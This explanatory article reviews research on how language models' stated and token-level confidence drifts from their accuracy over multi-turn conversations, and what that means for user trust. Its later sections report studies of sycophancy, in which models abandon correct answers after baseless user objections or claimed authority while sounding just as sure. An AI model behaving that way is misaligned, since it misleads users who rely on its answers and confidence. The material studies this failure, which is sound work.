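# When a Language Model's Confidence Stops Matching Its Correctness in Conversation, and How That Affects Users' Trust

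## What it means for confidence to match correctness during a conversation

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their answers express different degrees of confidence, from "certainly" to "I'm not sure". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. Researchers have mostly measured it on single questions with single answers. It is harder to measure in conversations because each reply depends on everything before it, and a model that is well calibrated at the first turn (one user message and the model's reply to it) may be poorly calibrated by the fifth.

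Suppose a user asks an assistant whether 2100 will be a leap year, and the assistant replies, "No, definitely not. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400." Two turns later, the user objects that 2100 is divisible by 4, so it must be a leap year. The assistant replies, "Yes, 2100 is definitely a leap year, since it is divisible by 4." The assistant uses "definitely" in both answers, although the first is correct and the second is wrong.

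The user's objection is an example of pushback, a message that disputes an answer with or without new evidence. The model's change of answer afterward is a flip. Researchers disagree about how much of the mismatch between confidence and correctness pushback explains. Some evidence points instead to the model's exposure to its own earlier answers, and some to a mismatch that exists before the conversation has properly begun. Comparing these explanations requires measuring the model's confidence and comparing it with correctness at each turn.

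### Reading a model's confidence

The word "definitely" is a rough measure of confidence, and the simplest improvement is to ask for a number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. Hedging words have to be translated into numbers first. According to the literature reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree well enough on five expressions, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", for clinicians and intelligence analysts to use them as a standard scale. Language models translate such words roughly as people do, but their numbers also vary with how plausible the model rates the statement itself.

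Other measures of confidence do not depend on how the model words its answer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a researcher who can see these probabilities can combine those for the tokens in the answer. A common choice is the geometric mean, which does not penalize long answers. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. However, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. Without them, a researcher can ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and measure the share of replies that match the answer. If 14 of 20 samples match, the answer's confidence is 0.70. In a conversation, each sample has to start from the same history.

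The remaining signal, P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". The researchers thus asked about confidence openly, as with a stated number, but took the result from the token probabilities.

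These measures of confidence give different results, partly because they measure different things. Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular string of words, so a model that strongly favors the right answer may still split its probability among several ways of wording it. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president." Agreement among samples measures repeatability, so a model that has learned a popular misconception can give the same wrong answer in all twenty samples and score 1.0.

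Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, forms a separate evaluation of its answer as the answer ends and draws on it later if someone asks for a confidence rating, rather than simply restating token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers replaced that activity in a high-confidence question with the activity from a low-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.

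Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set when given the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when given the original prompt. The experiment used single questions, so it does not measure how large the effect is across turns. But the preceding text changes at every turn of a conversation, so part of any rise in token probability between turn 1 and turn 4 may come from that change. At a minimum, a comparison across turns has to use one signal and elicit it the same way each time.

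### Calibration, discrimination and ECE

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No one can check the condition exactly with a finite number of answers, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. A reliability diagram is a graph of the outcome, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the graph into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

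$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within that bin. An ECE of zero is perfect. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins that each hold the same number of answers. This choice probably matters little. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability, changing how ECE was estimated moved the difference between the two by at most 0.027, while changing the preceding text moved it by an average of 0.287.

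Whether stated confidence or token probability has the lower ECE depends on the material. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability on multiple-choice questions in African languages. In English, the two ECEs were essentially equal.

A model can be well calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If a model is right 78% of the time and reports 78% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated.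 If it gives every right answer 0.99 confidence and every wrong one 0.95, but only 58% of its answers are right, it is very overconfident.

Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was clearly overconfident on them. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues report 0.71 for stated confidence and 0.75 for average token probability, a small difference. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidence is uninformative, while the spread of the token probabilities still separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

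If calibration worsens at some turn but correct answers still tend to get higher confidence scores than incorrect ones, one could in principle correct the problem by lowering every score from that turn on. This rescaling will not help if the ranking collapses too, because the scores no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

To follow calibration through a conversation, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, introduced ECE@T, which they used to show calibration getting worse after persuasive objections. It is ordinary ECE restricted to the answers at turn $T$:

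$$\text{ECE@T} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_{Tk}|}{|D_T|}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_{Tk}) - \text{conf}(B_{Tk})\bigr|$$

The set $D_T$ contains every conversation that reached turn $T$, and $B_{Tk}$ is the subset in confidence bin $k$. Zhang, Li and colleagues ended each conversation once the model had abandoned its initial answer, reasoning that later turns would concern a different belief. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the conversations at turn 5 are only those in which the model had kept its initial answer until then, so they are not a representative sample of all the conversations that began.

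### A gap over four turns

ECE@T has no sign, so a value of 0.25 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy at a given turn, is cruder but more useful for finding when a model starts to sound surer than it should. Positive values mean overconfidence.

Suppose there are 100 conversations of four turns each, and within each conversation the same question comes up at every turn, so every turn has an answer to grade.

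| Turn | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The divergence point is the first turn at which the signed gap exceeds a chosen tolerance and stays above it. With a tolerance of 0.10, that is turn 3, ignoring sampling error, which is not negligible with 100 conversations. With a tolerance of 0.05 it would be turn 2, and with 0.30 there would be no divergence point. How much overconfidence is tolerable depends on what the answers are used for, so it cannot be determined from the data.

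Pooling the turns would hide the change in calibration. Over all 400 answers, mean confidence is about 0.83 and accuracy is 0.68. That gap of 0.15 is much larger than the gap in the first two turns and much smaller than the gap in the last two.

The signed gap can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that at turn 1 half the answers had confidence 0.70 and were right 90% of the time, and the other half had confidence 0.90 and were right 66% of the time. Mean confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.78, so the signed gap is only 0.02, yet ECE@1 is 0.22. ECE@T is never smaller than the size of the signed gap, whatever the bins. The large gaps at turns 3 and 4 therefore guarantee poor calibration, but calibration could also be poor at turns 1 and 2, where the gaps are small, so it is worth computing both measures.

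The gap between confidence and accuracy can grow because confidence rises, accuracy falls, or both. Confidence may rise from 0.80 to 0.92 while accuracy stays at 0.78, or accuracy may fall from 0.78 to 0.60 while confidence stays at 0.80. In the table, both change between turns 2 and 3, and the gap grows by 0.19, of which 0.03 comes from rising confidence and 0.16 from falling accuracy. Most of the growth therefore comes from answers getting worse without a matching drop in confidence. The gap can grow even while confidence falls, if accuracy falls faster. A model whose confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.70 may appear more cautious, but if its accuracy drops from 0.78 to 0.50, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20.

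A model's confidence can rise during a conversation and still match its correctness, as long as its accuracy rises too. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models guess a hidden object or city from clues that arrived turn by turn. Confidence should rise in that setting because the model has more evidence each turn, and a model whose confidence stayed flat would be cause for concern.

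The accuracy column also doesn't show how many conversations changed in each direction. Accuracy fell by 16 points between turns 2 and 3, which could mean that 16 conversations went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, or equally that 26 went from right to wrong and 10 went the other way. A model in the second case is far less stable than one in the first, but their signed gaps are identical.

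### Why a single answer cannot be miscalibrated

The leap-year assistant was wrong at its fourth turn, but that error alone doesn't show that it was miscalibrated. If "definitely" amounts to a confidence of 0.95, a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong answer in that tone five times in a hundred, and this could be one of the five. The exception is a confidence of exactly 1, where a single error is enough to show miscalibration. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes the general point that the probability of an individual outcome cannot be learned from data, only the average over a sufficiently large set of cases.

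The leap-year answer belongs to many sets, including all fourth-turn answers, all answers after pushback, and all answers about calendars, and the model may be well calibrated on some sets and badly on others. Philosophers call the question of which set to use the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of the problem, accepts that different prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets and recommends choosing one that is calibrated on the sets you care about. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which is about fairness in scoring people, takes a more cautious view. It argues that checking calibration within groups gives information about narrower groups, but would give information about an individual only if the groups covered every relevant class.

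A model's divergence point can depend on which set of conversations is measured. In the example, confidence at turn 3 was 0.85 and 60 of 100 answers were right. Suppose that users had objected in 40 of those conversations, where only 12 answers were right, and that the other 60 conversations produced 48 right answers. If mean confidence was the same in both groups, the gap is 0.55 after an objection, far past the tolerance of 0.10, and 0.05 otherwise, which is within it. The claim that "this model diverges at turn 3" is therefore incomplete without a description of the conversations, and someone whose own conversations look different has little reason to expect divergence at the same turn.

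### Trust, reliance and overreliance

A mismatch between confidence and correctness matters mainly because people act on the answers. The standard terms for describing this, trust and reliance, come from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, which with a chat assistant means acting on its answer. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a student with an hour until a deadline may paste in an answer they don't much trust.

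It is important to keep the two apart because researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but a chat log shows only what people typed next. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' replies in real conversations into accepting, checking and challenging, and they caution that these labels describe visible acts, not private trust. Someone who moves on without comment counts as accepting, even if they looked the matter up elsewhere.

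Overreliance is also a failure of behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Some papers, such as *The Decision to Verify* (2026), define overreliance more simply as accepting an incorrect output, and underreliance as rejecting a correct one. This definition is easy to score, but it also counts people as overreliant when they had no better basis for deciding. It seems fairer to reserve the word for accepting wrong answers when checking, or using one's own judgment, would have given a better result.

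By that definition, accepting every answer can be sensible at one turn and a mistake at a later one. Suppose a user would get 70% of the questions in the four-turn example right unaided. Accepting every answer helps this user at turn 1, when the model is right 78% of the time. At turn 3 the model is right only 60% of the time, so the user would get ten fewer correct answers per hundred than they would unaided. Meanwhile, the model's average confidence has risen from 0.80 to 0.85, which gives a user who takes it at face value a reason to rely on the answers more.

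This user's trust needs high temporal specificity, Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what a system can do. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only long-term changes, and the user may not respond to a lapse in the middle of a session. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

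## The view that the gap opens when the user objects

The leap-year assistant gave up a correct answer as soon as the user objected, and it sounded just as sure of the wrong one. On one view, this is how the gap between confidence and correctness usually opens. This view requires accuracy to fall in the turn after an objection, and confidence to fall less or not at all. There is a great deal of evidence that accuracy falls, but the evidence about confidence is thinner and comes from older, smaller models.

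### Early evidence that models give in

Sycophancy is the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested and linked it to training. Developers tune assistants on human judgments about which responses are better, and in those data people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one.

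Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how accuracy changes when a user objects. In their FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer without explaining what was wrong with it, using one of five replies such as "Are you sure?". Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3.

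All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, yet all ten became less accurate. A model that is usually right can lose accuracy this way when an objection carries no information, because it has many more right answers to change than wrong ones. GPT-4, for example, was right about 88% of the time before the objection. It changed only 10.4% of its right answers, but that lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could have raised its accuracy by less than 4 points even if every new answer had been correct.

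### What happens to confidence

FlipFlop measured only accuracy. If a model's confidence fell by the same 17 points as its accuracy, it would be no more overconfident than before. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who introduced ECE@T, measured both accuracy and confidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and Natural Questions (real search queries). At the second turn, the user sent one of eight critical messages chosen at random. GPT-5 wrote the messages based on known persuasion strategies, and they ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." One of the eight suggested a different answer, but none offered evidence.

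ECE rose on all three question sets, by similar amounts for token probability and stated confidence:

| Question set | Token probability, turn 1 | Token probability, turn 2 | Stated confidence, turn 1 | Stated confidence, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.43% | 26.41% | 21.96% | 41.72% |
| SciQ | 7.32% | 21.56% | 15.12% | 32.09% |
| Natural Questions | 24.12% | 34.97% | 41.67% | 51.12% |

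For token probability, the rises are 19.98 points on TriviaQA, 14.24 on SciQ and 10.85 on Natural Questions (10.30 in the paper's text). The reliability diagrams show that the change was toward overconfidence. Of the conversations in which confidence rose after the objection, an average of 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one.

The effect varied a good deal between models. The rises were between 9 and 16 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, but only 5.26, 6.06 and 3.72 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how a current assistant would behave.

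The effect also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. When they used agreement among repeated samples, Llama's ECE rose by 8.33 points on TriviaQA, hardly changed on Natural Questions, and fell by 2.88 points on SciQ. This is possibly because answers vary more after an objection, which would lower measured confidence along with accuracy.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also recomputed the token probabilities of the answers from each turn with only the original question as context. Llama's ECE then stayed between 7.00% and 9.42% over five turns. The model's probabilities for its later answers were therefore reasonable when it had only the question, but inflated in the conversation that had produced those answers.

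So something in the conversation causes the overconfidence, but it may not be the objection, because removing the conversation removes the model's first answer as well as the user's message. The experiment also had no condition in which the user simply asked again. And because every conversation included an objection at turn 2, the experiment can't show how often gaps start this way when users are free to say what they like.

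### How far accuracy can fall

If confidence holds steady after an objection, the size of the gap depends on how many right answers the model gives up. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalT5k* with problems about cause and effect. In one, the model has to judge whether chocolate explains why countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates. (It doesn't, because national wealth drives both.) On 304 such problems, the researchers compared each model's first verdict with its verdict under pressure from the user.

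They report two rates. The bad flip rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong, and the good flip rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right. If $A$ is the accuracy before pressure, $b$ the bad flip rate and $g$ the good flip rate, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = A(1-b) + (1-A)g$$

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bad flip rate | Good flip rate |
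|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only about ten mistakes and corrected them all, but it also abandoned three quarters of its right answers. Its good flip rate is weak evidence that it found its mistakes, because each problem has only two possible verdicts, and a model that drops the wrong one ends up with the right one. GPT-3.5 began with the lowest accuracy and ended with the highest, because it had many errors to correct and kept most of its right answers.

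Geng and colleagues did not measure confidence. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 69 points under pressure, so its average confidence would have had to fall by as much to keep it from becoming more overconfident. Nothing in the results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma suggests that models lower their confidence that much. GPT-5.2 lost only 3.3 points of accuracy, so an objection would open little or no gap even if its confidence did not change.

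Models can also abandon right answers when nobody disputes them. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and published clinical cases and spread the options over several turns. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. At each later turn, the user offered another wrong option and asked whether the model would like to stick or switch. The test ended when the model picked a wrong option.

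Across 17 models, an average of 41.0% of answers to US licensing exam questions stayed correct to the end, compared with 57.4% accuracy when the models saw all the options at once. Excluding three Qwen 3 models reduces the average fall from 16.4 points to about 7.5. In a related test, those three models switched about half the time whether the suggested answer was right or wrong, which may reflect trouble with the stick-or-switch format more than deference to the user.

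GPT-5.2 again held up well, falling by less than one point. On the clinical cases, it kept to a correct diagnosis through every suggestion 76.2% of the time, but it kept to "none of the above", when that was the right answer, only 49.0% of the time. It could still tell good suggestions from bad ones. After first choosing "none of the above", it accepted 92.9% of correct suggestions and 20.1% of incorrect ones, compared with 94.4% and 53.0% for GPT-4o.

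### When a push outweighs a lead

Whether a model switches depends on how strongly the user's message favors another answer and on how firmly the model held its own. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured these separately on multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each option directly. A model's lead is the difference between the log probabilities of its own answer and the suggested one. (Yao and colleagues call this the gap, but it is unrelated to the gap between confidence and accuracy.) The push is the amount by which the user's message reduces the lead:

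$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

$$\text{push} = \text{lead before} - \text{lead after}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead, since otherwise its own answer remains more probable. Even then, it may not switch, because a third option may have the highest probability.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 and another option 0.10. The answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is about 1.95. The user says they think the other option is right, and the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.45. The lead falls by about 2.06, to −0.12, so the model switches. If the model had started at 0.97 and 0.01, the lead would have been 4.57, and the same drop would have left it favoring its own answer by about 12 to 1.

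The same arithmetic explains how a model can end up confident in its new answer. After a switch, the new answer's lead equals the push minus the old answer's original lead. If the push barely exceeds the original lead, the model is almost undecided, and its confidence should drop. With a push of 6 and an original lead of 1.95, the model would favor the user's suggestion by about 58 to 1.

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. When "I think the answer is X" came with the question, it shifted firmly and loosely held answers by fairly similar amounts, so the models mostly kept the firm ones. The released assistants followed the wrong suggestion on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, they followed it on 61–100%.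 OLMo 2 abandoned even the most firmly held fifth of its answers. Qwen2.5 was the exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

Surprisingly, the sentence had more effect once the model had already answered, which is some of the better evidence that objecting in a conversation has an effect of its own. Assistant training seems to be responsible. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without assistant training mostly kept their answers. Most of the assistants made from them abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

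Human preferences can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency was strongest after the models were trained on example responses, and later training on preferences reduced it.

### What a flip rate leaves out

A flip rate combines several effects with different consequences for calibration. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated them by replaying about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the user's line, so the researchers could subtract the changes that come from answering a second time.

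The user's wording changed which models looked sycophantic. On 240 moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared lines that stated the opposite opinion with lines that disputed the answer without offering another. Model rankings under the two kinds of line were unrelated (average correlation −0.01), although rankings within each kind agreed well. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its answer by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute raised the rate by 21.7 points and the opinion by 13.1.

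The older FlipFlop results are similar. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points after the reply "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

The supposed source of the objection also matters. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models all the evidence in a medical case, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented a wrong one as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbors without medical training. Every model was less accurate after seeing the opinion attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. Giving more weight to clinicians than to neighbors is sensible, so counting the whole drop as capitulation would be harsh. But the wrong diagnosis was the same in both cases, and the models already had the clinical findings that should have ruled it out.

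A flip rate also depends on how evenly the model's answers were split before the user objected. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's answer to each moral question 21 times before applying any pressure. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the samples were split than on questions where all 21 agreed. A test with more borderline questions will therefore produce a higher flip rate from the same model. Some of these flips are less worrying, since a model that is evenly split between two answers loses little accuracy on average by switching. But the samples all agreed on so many questions that those questions still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

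A flip may be a correction, which is the most serious problem for calibration. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, whose answers they could check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when the user applied no pressure, and in 70–91% under four of the six politely worded lines. Between 84.6% and 94.1% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any calculation and, when the user stated an opposing opinion, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Both models would have high flip rates, but Sonnet's flips raise accuracy and so tend to close the gap, while Haiku's tend to open it.

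This criticism is strong against ranking models by a single flip rate but weaker against the main evidence for the view. CausalT5k reports good and bad flips separately. The calibration results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma compare confidence with accuracy directly, so corrections would have lowered the measured overconfidence.

### Training models to resist pressure but not evidence

If some flips are corrections, training a model to flip less might make it ignore users who are right. Laban and colleagues had already fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on synthetic FlipFlop conversations, which cut its loss of accuracy by 60%. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to train resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence as separate skills.

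The researchers wrote two opposing passages of evidence for each question and paired each passage with claims to authority that applied three levels of pressure. A model should change its answer when the passage changes, but not when the user claims to be an expert. The training reward had separate terms for responding to evidence, resisting pressure, adopting the position the evidence supports, avoiding vague agreement and getting facts right.

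Resisting pressure and following the evidence proved to be largely separable skills. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B without the term for resisting pressure, its answers drifted about five times as much under pressure (a score of 0.155 instead of 0.031), while its faithfulness to the evidence barely changed. Without the term for following the evidence, faithfulness fell by about half and drift rose only to 0.048. With the full training, the five models tested also gave in 16 to 17 percentage points less often when users suggested a wrong answer along with the question, a kind of pressure that was not in the training data.

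This training is promising but largely untested as a remedy for pushback in conversation. The pressure in training came with the question rather than after an answer. On a test that did use "Are you sure?" as a follow-up, the models had given in only 0–6% of the time before training, which left little room for improvement. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on that test, yet Yao and colleagues found that it abandoned nearly all of its loosely held answers after a slightly stronger objection, which illustrates how much these tests depend on wording and materials. Even a model that resisted every baseless objection would keep whatever overconfidence it had at turn 1.

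### Newer models

Newer models still abandon correct answers when users object, but some do so far more often than others. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five reasoning models on questions about images that each model had first answered correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Grok 4.2 adopted it 10.8% of the time, averaged over five kinds of pressure. The figures were 23.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44.0% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.5% for Mistral Small 4.

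The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often corrected itself on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems. Rechecking a calculation may be easier than rechecking what one has seen in a picture, but the two studies also used different messages, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed.

At the other extreme, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers to the moral questions, even where its own samples had been split. Like Islam and colleagues, they measured changes of answer, not confidence, so the best measurements of overconfidence after an objection are still those from the small models of 2024. If Opus 5 is equally steady on questions with right answers, pushback can't explain any overconfidence that develops in its conversations.

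## The view that the gap opens when the model sees its own earlier answer

Before each reply, a chat assistant's model normally receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier answers. On a second view, the presence of an earlier answer in that text is enough to make the model surer of it, although nobody has added any evidence. The model could then grow overconfident over a conversation even if the user never objects, which might explain gaps between confidence and correctness in models that do not give in to users.

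This view is hard to test because in ordinary conversations the model's earlier answer and the user's next message appear together. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that Llama's overconfidence disappeared when they removed the conversation, but that removed both the answer and the message. A proper test has to remove only the answer.

### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which is smaller than the Gemma model whose confidence ratings Kumaran later studied. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each option, rescaled so that confidence roughly matched accuracy on a separate set of 40,000 questions.

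The second turn repeated the question and added advice from another language model. The researchers varied three things:

- They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".
- The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was itself replaced with "xx".
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%, in steps of 10. (There was no adviser. The researchers made up both the advice and the accuracy.)

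Gemma then gave a final answer. It answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. The experiment would be impossible with people, who can't report their confidence in an answer and then forget having given it.

Averaged across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With its answer visible, Gemma changed it only when the advice opposed it. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39.2% of the time when the answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden.

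Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by an average of 0.21. The cleanest comparison is with blank advice, where the second turn contains no new information about the city. Average confidence in the first answer rose by 0.210 when that answer was visible, but by only 0.001 when it was hidden. Gemma kept every visible answer in this condition, so its accuracy could not have changed, and the signed gap must have grown by the full 0.21. The gap opened entirely because confidence rose, whereas after an objection it opens mainly because accuracy falls.

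### How far advice should move confidence

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's reactions to advice with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a model has confidence $p$ in its answer to a two-option question, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other option, its confidence should become

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

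Suppose the model starts at 0.80 confidence and the opposing adviser is right 70% of the time. The top of the fraction is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the bottom is 0.24 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.38. The model should keep its answer, but its confidence should fall to about 0.63.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, the model's confidence should fall by about 0.17 from 0.80. At Gemma's average, it would fall by about 0.43, to 0.37, and the model would switch its answer. Agreeing advice moved confidence 1.095 times as far as it should have, which is close to the correct amount. In the example, confidence would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, where Bayes' rule gives 0.90.

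The formula also shows when a model should switch answers. The new confidence $p'$ falls below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $a$, which means the adviser is more likely to be right than the model. The switching point should therefore equal the adviser's accuracy: 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for advisers who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, its switching points were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance, yet Gemma mostly deferred to that adviser when its own confidence was below 0.77.

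A visible first answer counteracts this deference. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that opposing advice still moved Gemma's confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. In the example, the advice lowers confidence by 0.34 and seeing the answer raises it by 0.21, leaving it at 0.67. This is close to the correct 0.63 only because the two errors nearly cancel.

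The errors do not cancel in every model. The table shows the average final confidence in the first answer minus the confidence given by Bayes' rule. Positive numbers mean the model was too sure of its first answer.

| Advice | Gemma 3 12B, answer hidden | Gemma 3 12B, answer visible | GPT-4o, answer hidden | GPT-4o, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 | −0.154 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 | −0.015 | 0.047 |
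| Opposes | −0.300 | 0.086 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

The columns where the model can see its earlier answer matter most, because that answer is visible in a normal conversation. With no advice, both models became overconfident in their first answers. With opposing advice, Gemma remained slightly overconfident in its first answer, while GPT-4o lost far too much confidence in its own and switched 83.8% of the time. Because there were only two options, GPT-4o was then overconfident in the other one. Its results after opposing advice therefore fit the view that the gap opens when a user objects, and its results without advice fit the view that the gap opens when the model sees its own answer.

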